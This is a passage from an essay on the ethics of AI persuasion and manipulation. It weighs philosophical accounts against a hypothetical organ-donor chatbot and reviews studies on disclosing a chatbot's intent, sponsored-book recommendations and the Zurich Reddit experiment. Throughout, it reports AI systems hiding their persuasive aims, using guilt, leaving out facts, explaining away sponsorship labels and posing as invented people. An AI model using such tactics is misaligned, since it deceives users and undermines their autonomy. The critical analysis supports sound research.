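One idea is that manipulation bypasses people's reason. The usual example is a subliminal advert that makes viewers buy a drink without noticing the advert. Such adverts probably don't work, but they would clearly be manipulative if they did.

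The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypassing" means that people don't deliberate at all, the definition covers almost nothing, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do. If it means any non-rational influence, too much counts as manipulation, including showing smokers pictures of diseased lungs that tell them nothing new, and wearing a suit to a job interview. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but telling which ones are is more or less the same problem as telling which influences are manipulative.

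None of the messages to Alex bypasses her reason in the strict sense, but the appeals to pride and guilt do in the loose sense. The lie is harder to classify. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. But this lie works only if Alex reasons that the five will live and nobody will die, so she should push. Her only mistake is starting from a false premise. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's view fits this case better. He thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

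### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Their account explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't consent to or resist an influence they don't know about. On this account, the lie is manipulative because Alex has no time to find out that the electronic system doesn't exist. The appeals to pride and guilt aren't manipulative, because she can hear what the voice is doing.

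Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The target usually knows what is happening, and most of us would still call it manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it sometimes fails for this reason. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager whose intentions are obvious when he nags his parents for a new phone.

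The version about intentions is still useful because it would count the undeclared donor chatbot as manipulative for hiding its aim, even if the chatbot used only plain arguments.

### Trickery

On the trickery account, manipulators get people to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or an excessive interest in something unimportant. Robert Noggle defended a version of this account in 1996. The lie counts as trickery, and so does the appeal to pride, if we assume that becoming a hero is a poor reason to kill somebody.

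Whether the appeal to guilt is manipulative depends on whether Alex would deserve to feel guilty. If she ought to push the man, guilt about not doing it would be fitting. If pushing him would be murder, that guilt would be misplaced and the warning would be a trick. So one can't classify the message without first solving the footbridge dilemma, which philosophers have debated for decades.

The same problem arises on the donor website. Whether people should feel guilty about not registering depends on whether they have a duty to donate their organs. A health service that believes in this duty could sincerely regard its guilt trips as moral education. This may be acceptable in a philosophical theory, but it is a serious weakness in a rule for chatbots, because the people who most want to use guilt will be the most confident that listeners deserve it.

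Nagging is the best counterexample to the trickery account. Someone may give in at the tenth request just to make the nagging stop, without believing anything false or feeling anything inappropriate.

### Pressure

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an example in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced, to stay on good terms with him. Alex's guilt message is manipulative on this account, because it attaches a lifelong cost to refusing. (One might object that the voice only predicts the cost. But Alex may feel guilty partly because somebody told her she would.)

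The lie makes pushing the man seem easy but puts no pressure on Alex. Deception is the main counterexample to the view that all manipulation is pressure. The best-known case is Shakespeare's Iago, who destroys Othello mostly by misleading him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but leaves unclear what the two have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery makes them misjudge the situation, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and thinks cases of manipulation merely resemble each other to varying degrees.

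Chatbots can also combine pressure and trickery in an unusual way. A chatbot that says "I'll be so disappointed if you don't register" puts pressure only on visitors who think it can be disappointed. If it can't, the pressure depends on tricking them into believing that it can.

### When nobody meant to manipulate

Suppose the health service trains its chatbot by rewarding it for every registration, and the chatbot starts using guilt because it increases registrations. Nobody at the health service chose this tactic, and philosophers dispute whether the model can intend anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery account is hard to apply to such cases because it focuses on the manipulator's intentions.

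Some accounts of manipulation can apply to an AI agent even if it has no mind. Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether the belief or emotion must be faulty in the manipulator's eyes or faulty in fact. Only the first view requires a manipulator with a mind. On the second, undeserved guilt is the result of trickery whatever produced it. One can also judge whether a message went unnoticed, bypassed deliberation or put pressure on someone, whatever its source intended. But definitions that mention hidden intentions or require deliberate influence apply only if someone has those intentions.

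*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects seem the most useful basis for the donor chatbot. A health service that rewards the chatbot only for registrations and never reads its conversations should expect some harmful effects.

Michael Klenk's 2022 account supports a similar conclusion. He thinks people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons to do what they want. This resembles Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter, who doesn't care about truth. The health service's reward scheme is a clear case of such indifference, even if the model itself can't be caring or indifferent.

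### Two accounts made for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes a more technical approach. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation could draw on, and ways to measure each, but doesn't propose a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A diagram of causes and effects can reveal such incentives. In the example above, the chatbot's reply affects how guilty the visitor feels, her guilt affects whether she registers, and her registration produces a reward. This path from reply to reward runs through her guilt, so the chatbot has an incentive to control her guilt. It may not act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little training to learn that guilt works.

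A system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim about machine minds and doesn't excuse the designers. They discuss a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system intended an action it performed if it had alternatives and none had a better expected result under its own model of the world and goals. The reply-picking system in the experiments on UK political issues comes close to meeting this test because it always sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. The test is harder to apply to an ordinary language model that has only been told to persuade, because its model of the world is hidden in its internal workings.

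*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people what they noticed, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

Judging *harm* requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms. Registering people by default greatly increases registrations, because changing a default takes effort. One could call this beneficial manipulation, or say that it harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

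These features would be more helpful for inspecting a chatbot than for judging a single message. Of Alex's four messages, only the lie is clearly covert. Whether the others involve an incentive or intent depends on how engineers built the system that sent them. An appeal to guilt, for example, could be a chance output in one chatbot and a result of training in another.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Christian Tarsney calls an AI's statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which roughly means with the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition depends on intent. He argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than we usually apply to people.

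Applying the test to Alex requires knowing what she would decide after learning the facts and thinking calmly. If she would refuse to push the man, then any message that gets her to push him is manipulative, including the plain argument. If she would push him, none of the messages is manipulative, although the lie is still deceptive. Neither result is very appealing, because shouting accurate information in an emergency doesn't seem manipulative, and a liar still seems to wrong Alex even if she would have made the same choice without the lie.

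The table shows whether each message is manipulative on each account.

| Account | Plain argument | Pride | Guilt | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, loosely | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Hidden influence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes | If undeserved | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Covert; the rest depends on the system |
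| Tarsney | If Alex would refuse on reflection | If Alex would refuse on reflection | If Alex would refuse on reflection | If Alex would refuse on reflection |

Tarsney's test works better on the donor website, where nobody has to decide in seconds. The health service could randomly assign visitors to a chatbot that uses guilt or one that uses plain arguments. A month after people register, it could send them the information from its balanced chatbot and ask whether they still want to be on the register. If many more people from the guilt group withdrew, that would be good evidence that guilt had led people away from choices they would endorse. The health service wouldn't need to settle what guilt people deserved to feel or what the chatbot intended.

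### What people find acceptable

Guerini and colleagues tested their messages on 124 psychology students at a university in northern Italy. The students were about 21 years old on average, and 94 were women. The persuader was a stationmaster for some students, chosen at random, and an intelligent surveillance system for the others. Each student judged all four messages in three scenarios: the switch dilemma, the footbridge dilemma, and a catastrophe in which pushing the man would prevent an epidemic that would kill half the world's population. The students answered yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use these words.

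| Message | Switch | Footbridge | Catastrophe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 60% | 43% | 65% | 57% |
| Lie | 62% | 40% | 61% | 55% |
| Appeal to pride | 44% | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Appeal to guilt | 23% | 22% | 29% | 24% |

(Elsewhere the paper splits the 60 per cent for the plain argument at the switch into 69 per cent for one persuader and 62 per cent for the other, which can't both be right. The 69 is probably a misprint for 59, which would fit the other averages.)

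Across all the messages, 43 per cent of the answers were "yes", with no significant difference between human and machine persuaders. Guerini and colleagues suggest that people judge what the persuader says more than who says it, or that they hold machines to the same moral obligations as humans. But each student saw only one kind of persuader, and a machine that shouts a warning on a railway is not much like a chatbot that talks to the public about organ donation.

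The result for emotional appeals is more informative because those messages repeated the plain argument and added only one claim. Promising Alex that she would be a hero lowered acceptance by 20 points, and warning her about guilt lowered it by 33. All the messages served the same end, so the students can't have been judging them only by the lives at stake.

Strikingly, the students objected most to guilt, the usual counterexample to the hidden influence account, and so little to the lie. But they were asked whether the words were acceptable, and few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Some students may have thought that the lie manipulated Alex but was justified by the five lives at stake.

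The second study, which Stock and colleagues summarise, used 237 people in the United States, recruited online. It confirmed most of the earlier results, including the ranking of the messages. The researchers also asked participants about machine persuasion in general, and 81 per cent agreed that it was morally unacceptable. Neither this attitude nor participants' age or gender had a detectable influence on how they judged the specific messages.

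Stock and colleagues go too far when they call the general attitude a prejudice and conclude that it plays no role in how people assess real persuasive systems. Only about 45 participants didn't share the attitude, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between them and the rest. The participants also didn't judge any real systems. Someone who objects to machine persuasion may be thinking of advertising or election campaigns, and can consistently make an exception for a runaway trolley. The donor chatbot falls somewhere in between because it could save lives, but there is no emergency to excuse its persuasion.

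### Why people tolerated the lie

Stock and colleagues use responsibility to explain why people tolerate lying. Someone who persuades Alex with an honest argument leaves her with part of the responsibility, because she knows what she is doing, while someone who lies to her keeps all of it. They think people may respect a persuader who takes the blame.

This explanation may be right, but the study's own figures give it little support. When people judge someone who acts directly, and so bears full responsibility, they distinguish sharply between the dilemmas. In the surveys that Guerini and colleagues cite, 77 to 90 per cent accepted pulling the switch, but only 10 to 27 per cent accepted pushing the man. If liars also bear full responsibility, acceptance of their lies should show a similar gap. Instead, it fell from 62 per cent at the switch to 40 per cent on the footbridge, much like acceptance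 of the plain argument, which fell from 60 to 43 per cent.

Simpler explanations are possible. The lie is the only message that doesn't ask Alex to kill someone knowingly, so participants may have felt that it spared her a terrible decision, though only until she found out what she had done. The question also never described the message as a lie, so some participants may not have thought much about the dishonesty. Neither explanation would justify a health service lying about the transplant queue, because it would be getting people to agree to something about their own bodies on false terms.

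The averages also conceal a disagreement. Guerini and colleagues looked for patterns in how the students' answers varied. Apart from a general tendency to accept or reject persuasion, the clearest pattern had lies at one end and plain arguments at the other. In the American study, the participants fell into three groups:

- 33 per cent saw nothing morally positive in machine persuasion.
- 38 per cent were neutral about persuasion in general and relatively tolerant of lies.
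- 29 per cent were very positive about persuasion and preferred plain arguments.

Some people seem to favour the honest message and others the lie, in roughly equal numbers, so the similar scores for truth and lies don't show that people are indifferent between them.

### Matching the method to the listener's morals

Because people differ so much, Stock and colleagues propose that a persuasive system should adapt its methods to each listener's moral attitudes. In their example, a system is designed to persuade a doctor to live more healthily. She might find emotional appeals unacceptable but have no objection to new medical evidence. They hope researchers will find personality profiles that allow systems to persuade people in more acceptable ways.

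This is a sensible reason for restraint, but Guerini and colleagues had suggested using the same information to maximise the impact of persuasion, by targeting people who score high on acceptance. A donor chatbot built that way would lie only to visitors who find lying relatively acceptable.

Those visitors could still complain, because the participants in these studies judged words addressed to Alex, and a person who approves of lying to Alex hasn't agreed to be lied to herself. She can't agree to a particular lie and still be deceived by it, though she can agree in advance to a kind of influence, as people do when they watch a magician or ask a friend to nag them about going to the gym. In those cases people choose the method, know roughly what to expect, and can stop it. A system that infers her tolerance from her personality doesn't give her that choice, knowledge, or control.

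A system could ask users how they prefer to be persuaded. Al Anaissy and colleagues describe a study by Kaptein and others in which users chose whether a system would try to influence them by citing authorities or by citing what most people do. This was more effective than predicting their preference from their behaviour or personality, apparently because people felt committed to a method they had chosen. The donor chatbot could ask visitors whether they would rather hear from transplant surgeons or from other donors, and this might increase registrations.

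Even real consent doesn't settle whether a method is manipulative. Consent means the method isn't hidden, and it removes much of the pressure if the listener can stop whenever she likes, but she can still be tricked. A visitor who asks the chatbot to make her feel guilty can still end up with guilt she doesn't deserve. Someone who grew up with guilt trips may tolerate them because they seem normal, and may also be especially easy to hurt with them. Tarsney's test depends on whether she would endorse her choice with better information and more time, whatever she thinks of the method.

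A listener's moral attitudes are therefore a better reason to avoid a method than to use one. If the doctor dislikes emotional appeals, the system should drop them, even if they are harmless on every account of manipulation. But if a visitor says she doesn't mind them, the health service still has to check that its claims are true and that the feelings it stirs up are fair. The service could let people opt out of emotional appeals, but it shouldn't lie to them even if they consent to it.

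### Sound arguments and concealed aims

The experiments on UK political issues suggest that language models persuade people mainly by giving them information. A manipulative chatbot might therefore use only true statements that its deployer has carefully selected, instead of lies or guilt trips.

Manipulation and rational persuasion may not exclude each other, because a persuader can give someone reasons while leaving others out. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, cites a definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, under which a persuader rationally persuades someone if he changes her attitude only by giving her reasons, she changes it because she recognises those reasons, and he intends all this. The definition has no condition about reasons he leaves out. McKenna imagines a philosopher who claims to summarise both sides of a debate but slants the summary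 towards his own view. The philosopher is clearly being manipulative, but he may well also be persuading rationally.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives this a precise definition. Anna is defending abortion rights in a conversation with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. This is *rational manipulation*, which has five conditions:

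- The persuader wants to convince the listener of something.
- The persuader sincerely believes it and thinks it justified.
- The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
- The persuader deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it would mislead her.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

The health service could easily meet them all. Doctors often keep a donor's body on a ventilator until the operation to remove the organs. The health service may worry that some visitors who learned this would wrongly conclude that doctors give up early on registered donors. If it therefore instructs the undeclared chatbot never to mention ventilators, it is rationally manipulating the visitors who would have wanted to know.

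Breakey thinks that persuading people with selected evidence wrongs them even when the conclusion is true, because they haven't consented to it and it works only if they don't know about it. It replaces their judgement of the evidence with the persuader's and makes their later choices less their own. It can also backfire, because a belief that rests on selected evidence is fragile. An organ donor who first learns about ventilators from an alarming newspaper story may leave the register and stop trusting the health service.

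Breakey argues that rational manipulation is objectionable even though we put up with far less rational influences, such as jingles and attractive models in adverts. People expect those influences and can step back from them to think, which they can't do in the same way when manipulation has affected the evidence they would think with. A listener who believes she has heard the whole story also has no reason to look further, which weakens the objection that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and could do their own research.

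A more serious objection is that true beliefs sometimes matter more than perfect candour. Stephen John has argued that climate scientists may simplify their findings in ways that are not entirely honest if people will otherwise dismiss well-established science. McKenna replies that this may hold for a danger as great as climate change but doesn't generalise. He adds that such simplification may backfire, because many people who reject scientific claims already suspect scientists of hiding things. Breakey likewise allows an exception only for rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. A runaway trolley would qualify. A donor register also saves lives, but it runs for decades, so a health service would have to make the exception every day.

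Selecting evidence is not always manipulative, because nobody can mention everything. Breakey accepts that a persuader with little time may concentrate on her best points. This excuse is weaker for a chatbot because it writes quickly, though its readers' patience is still limited. It could at least link to the facts it leaves out.

The conditions also assume a persuader who has beliefs and suppresses evidence deliberately. If the health service writes the instruction about ventilators, the health service is such a persuader. But a model rewarded for registrations might learn to stop mentioning ventilators without anyone deciding that it should. Strictly speaking, that would not be rational manipulation. Breakey notes that an argument can fail one of his conditions and still be wrong for the same reasons. This seems a good example, since the visitor loses the same information in both cases.

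Declaring the chatbot's aim changes the case because it affects the condition about the listener's expectations. People know that a salesperson will not list a car's faults, so they look for those elsewhere. Similarly, a visitor who knows that the chatbot argues for registration can look elsewhere for the arguments against it. But she may expect more candour from a health service than from a car dealer. Breakey discusses doctors who recommend a treatment while also owing their patients the information needed for consent. He thinks rational manipulation is possible in such mixed roles. A chatbot that declares its aim would be less likely to manipulate visitors if it also said that it presents only one side.

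Suppose the undeclared chatbot mentions ventilators and everything else a visitor might want to know, and conceals only its aim. It no longer meets Breakey's conditions for manipulation. It probably isn't manipulative by Tarsney's test either, since a visitor with all the relevant facts is unlikely to choose something she would later reject. It is still manipulative on the view that hidden intentions are enough. This visitor has less to complain about than one who never heard about the ventilators, because her decision rests on good reasons. But she mistook an advocate for a neutral adviser, so she couldn't take its aim into account when deciding how closely to check what it told her.

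## Disclosing that the machine is trying to persuade

The right sentence on the screen would stop a visitor from mistaking the donor chatbot for a neutral adviser. Telling her "you're talking to an AI" would not disclose that the chatbot is designed to persuade her to register. A deployer can disclose at least five things about a persuasive AI agent.

| Disclosure | What the health service might write | What it helps a visitor judge |
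|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're talking to an AI." | Whether the speaker has lived through anything it describes |
| Intent | "It will argue that you should register as a donor." | Which way its choice of facts will lean |
| Sponsor | "The health service runs it and pays for it." | Who wants her to agree, and where to complain |
| Method | "It picks arguments to suit what you tell it." | Which techniques to watch for |
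| Instructions | The full text that the health service gave the model | Whether the other disclosures are accurate |

People often know some of these and not others. Someone who answers a call from a charity knows what the caller wants, but may not realise that the caller is a machine. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot for advice knows it is a machine, but may think it is looking for the best product for her. (A persuader could also disclose its own moral view, which raises separate problems.)

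### Why a hidden aim may wrong the listener

Some philosophers think hidden influence is manipulative by definition. The case against hiding a persuasive aim can do without that definition:

1. A listener has to decide how far to trust a speaker, what to check and when to look elsewhere.
2. The speaker's aim is relevant to that decision, because people who want a particular result tend to choose facts that favour it.
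3. A persuader that hides its aim leaves the listener to decide on a false assumption.
4. The deployer hides the aim because she would probably respond differently if she knew it.
5. Withholding relevant information from someone to get the response one wants takes over a decision that was hers.
6. So hiding the aim wrongs her, even if every argument she hears is sound.

The second premise holds even if an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. A chatbot can make dozens of factual claims in ten minutes, and checking them all wouldn't reveal what the chatbot left out.

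The third premise fails when the aim is obvious, as with a street fundraiser. A health service's aim is less obvious because it both campaigns and gives impartial advice.

A more difficult objection to the fifth premise is that listeners may overreact to learning that a speaker is an advocate, and dismiss good arguments they would otherwise have accepted. Hiding the aim might then help them reason better. But a court could use the same excuse to hide from jurors that one side had paid an expert witness. Most of us would rather the jurors knew, and heard the lawyers argue about how much the payment mattered.

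### The persuasion knowledge model

The fourth premise is a prediction about how people behave. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright explained why it might be true with their *persuasion knowledge model*. Over their lives, people learn which tactics others, such as advertisers and salespeople, use to persuade them and how to cope with those tactics. They use this knowledge along with what they know about the topic and the speaker.

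When a listener recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. A shopper may take "That coat suits you" as information about the coat until she remembers that the shop assistant earns commission. Similarly, a visitor who knows that an organ donation chatbot is trying to persuade her may still believe its figure for the number of people waiting for a kidney, but she may also wonder why it gave her that figure and not the share of registered donors who ever donate.

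According to the model, people who notice an attempt to persuade them may resist it, or they may decide that the advocate has a good case. But the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of *reactance*, published in 1966, holds that people push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose, so a warning might just make them angry.

Under the persuasion knowledge model, a disclosure should affect listeners only if they learn something new from it about the attempt to persuade them. A label identifying the speaker as a machine may therefore have very little effect.

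### Labelling the machine or revealing its aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, talked about it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the policy. Its instructions, taken from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign for the policy.

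The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout it. For the third, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and the part of its instructions that told it to hide its goal. Their banner said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to.

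| | No label | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Change in attitude (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "It tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| The campaign's approach is acceptable (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| The campaign deserves a penalty (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

(The last three rows are the researchers' statistical estimates for someone who began with a neutral attitude to the policy. The "penalty" score combines questions such as whether the organisation is untrustworthy and whether the public should hold it accountable.)

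The AI label made no detectable difference. That could mean either that labels have no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The researchers therefore ran an *equivalence test*. They decided beforehand to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero, then tested whether the data ruled out effects of 3.7 points or more.

The label's estimated effect was a rise of 0.06 points (90 per cent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08), adjusted for participants' first ratings and the policy they discussed. The whole interval lies within the limits, so the test ruled out an effect beyond them in either direction. The label may still have reduced persuasion by a point or two.

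The likely reason is that participants didn't need the label. In the group without one, 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 30 per cent remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an earlier study by Boissin and colleagues, in which AI dialogues were about as persuasive when people thought a human was writing. This makes it more likely that AI's lead over expert human persuaders would persist with an AI label.

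Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half, compared with the label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw this disclosure were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more. In the chat itself, 15.5 per cent of them openly disagreed at least once, about twice as many as in the other groups. They weren't significantly angrier. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance.

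The same disclosure also made the chatbot seem more manipulative and damaged the campaign's standing, although the chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups. People found the campaign's approach less acceptable, but the average scores remained on the favourable side of the midpoint, 4.

The main limitation is that the card disclosed several things at once, including the chatbot's instructions to conceal its goal. Some participants may have objected to the secrecy more than to the persuasion. The declared version of the donor chatbot would have no such instructions to reveal, so it might lose less of its persuasive effect and much less goodwill. A fourth group, with a chatbot that openly stated its aim, would have tested this.

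The study also used policies on which chatbots had already proved especially persuasive, and tested only one model with one style of persuasion. The choice of policies seems to matter little, because the disclosure reduced persuasion by similar amounts for the more and less persuadable halves of the policies. It is harder to say how much persuasion remained, because every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot. Some of the 6.3 points may come from people thinking about the policy again.

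Participants also had to stay for two turns. A visitor to a real website could read the card and leave, which would make a disclosed persuader even less effective than it was in the study.

### Warning people about chatbots in general

A warning may work even if it reveals nothing about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present only one side. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side the chatbot would take.

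Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, the general warning alone reduced it by 3.2 points, and the general warning with a specific sentence added reduced it by 3.5. That difference isn't significant, but both estimates are imprecise, so adding the specific sentence could still make the warning noticeably more or less effective. The experiment didn't test the specific warning on its own.

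"About half" is a rough figure because two problems affect it in opposite directions. The chatbots argued against participants' first opinions unless these were near the middle of the scale, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean. A warning can't prevent that, so the warnings may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. But the way Orchinik and Rand calculated the average may have inflated it. They averaged percentage reductions from 32 small comparisons and gave more weight to the more precise ones, and a reduction looks both larger and more precise when the unwarned group happened to move a lot.

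If the result holds up in peer review, it will be useful against persuaders who would never label themselves, because a school or broadcaster could give the general warning without help from the people running the chatbot. But the warning might also lead listeners to discount honest chatbots, including the balanced version of the donor chatbot. It is encouraging that participants' overall trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly, but neither experiment included a chatbot that gave both sides.

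### Sponsored books

Disclosure had much less effect in an online bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone picking at random would choose one 20 per cent of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

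| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.)

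The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, since the standard errors suggest a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about one. The people who saw labels also took part two to three weeks after those who didn't, so they weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. But even a fall of 12.5 points would remove less than a third of the chatbot's lead over random choice, compared with the half that disclosure removed in the political experiments.

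The results may differ because people learned different things from the disclosures. A "Sponsored" label describes a product, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed it without seeing the chatbot's advice as persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner described the chatbot as trying to change participants' minds. Shoppers may also have learned less from the labels because most people expect shops to promote things.

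Shoppers also had less to fall back on than people hearing a chatbot argue for a policy, who can keep their original opinion if they distrust it. Someone choosing from thousands of unfamiliar books needs advice, and the chatbot promoting the sponsored book also described the alternatives. It typically described them flatly or added caveats, and labeling the sponsored book did not correct that.

The persuader could also use the disclosure to persuade, as some models did when they presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. In the UK experiment, the chatbot didn't know about the card, so it couldn't explain it away.

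Donor registration seems closer to the political experiments, because a doubtful visitor can choose not to register. But visitors may already expect a health service to favour donation, in which case they would learn little from a disclosure and the service would lose few registrations. Showing the disclosure to a random half of visitors would reveal whether it reduces registrations, but the service would then be hiding the machine's aim from the other half.

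Chatbots that hid their intent sold fewer sponsored books than those that didn't. To stay unnoticed, the models tailored their recommendations less and were less dismissive of other books. Deployers may therefore face a trade-off between secrecy and persuasiveness.

### Invented people on Reddit

In the UK experiment, most participants knew that they were talking to a machine, but many didn't know its purpose. The 3.8 million members of Change My View, a forum on the website Reddit, post opinions and invite others to change them, and they reward a successful argument with a symbol called a "delta". They knew that the replies were attempts to persuade them, but not that some came from a machine.

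In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written replies there without telling anyone. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another model had guessed members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that some replies could exploit these details. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that this model had been falsely told that the members had consented.

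The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* summarises the results in the researchers' unpublished draft. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The draft reported success rates of 18 per cent for tailored replies and 17 per cent for generic ones, so profiling the members seems to have made almost no difference. The rate for human members was about 3 per cent. But 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8 per cent, so the AI rates must leave out many comments or count something else. The experiment also had no group that knew about the AI, so it can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

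Critics objected most to the lack of consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are debating people. The moderators said the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. They also doubted that the experiment was necessary, since OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving its members.

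The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the experiment. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), they argued that paid volunteers in artificial settings don't behave like people who don't know they are being persuaded, and that malicious users of AI would not ask for consent. They had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They also said the ethics committee had approved their approach. The committee had in fact advised them to justify it better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

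The point about realism is fair, since all the experiments on disclosure used volunteers who knew they were in a study. But it doesn't explain why the accounts had invented life stories. When someone says that she was raped, readers give weight to what she says because she was there. A machine that claims the same experience is fabricating evidence, which it didn't need to do to argue secretly.

Salvi and colleagues took a middle way between full disclosure and none. They recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and told them about the sponsored products afterwards. This was less realistic than the Zurich experiment, but it let people choose whether to be deceived.

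The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the study gave important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities.

For the donor register, the case shows that an AI label is worth having where readers would otherwise assume they were hearing from a person. Visitors to the health service's own website can probably tell that the chatbot is a machine, but readers of a forum for bereaved families would assume that a person wrote each post. A post there beginning "My sister is alive because a stranger registered" would mean nothing if no sister existed. Readers might easily guess that its author supported donation, but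 that wouldn't help them discover that the sister was invented.

### What the law requires

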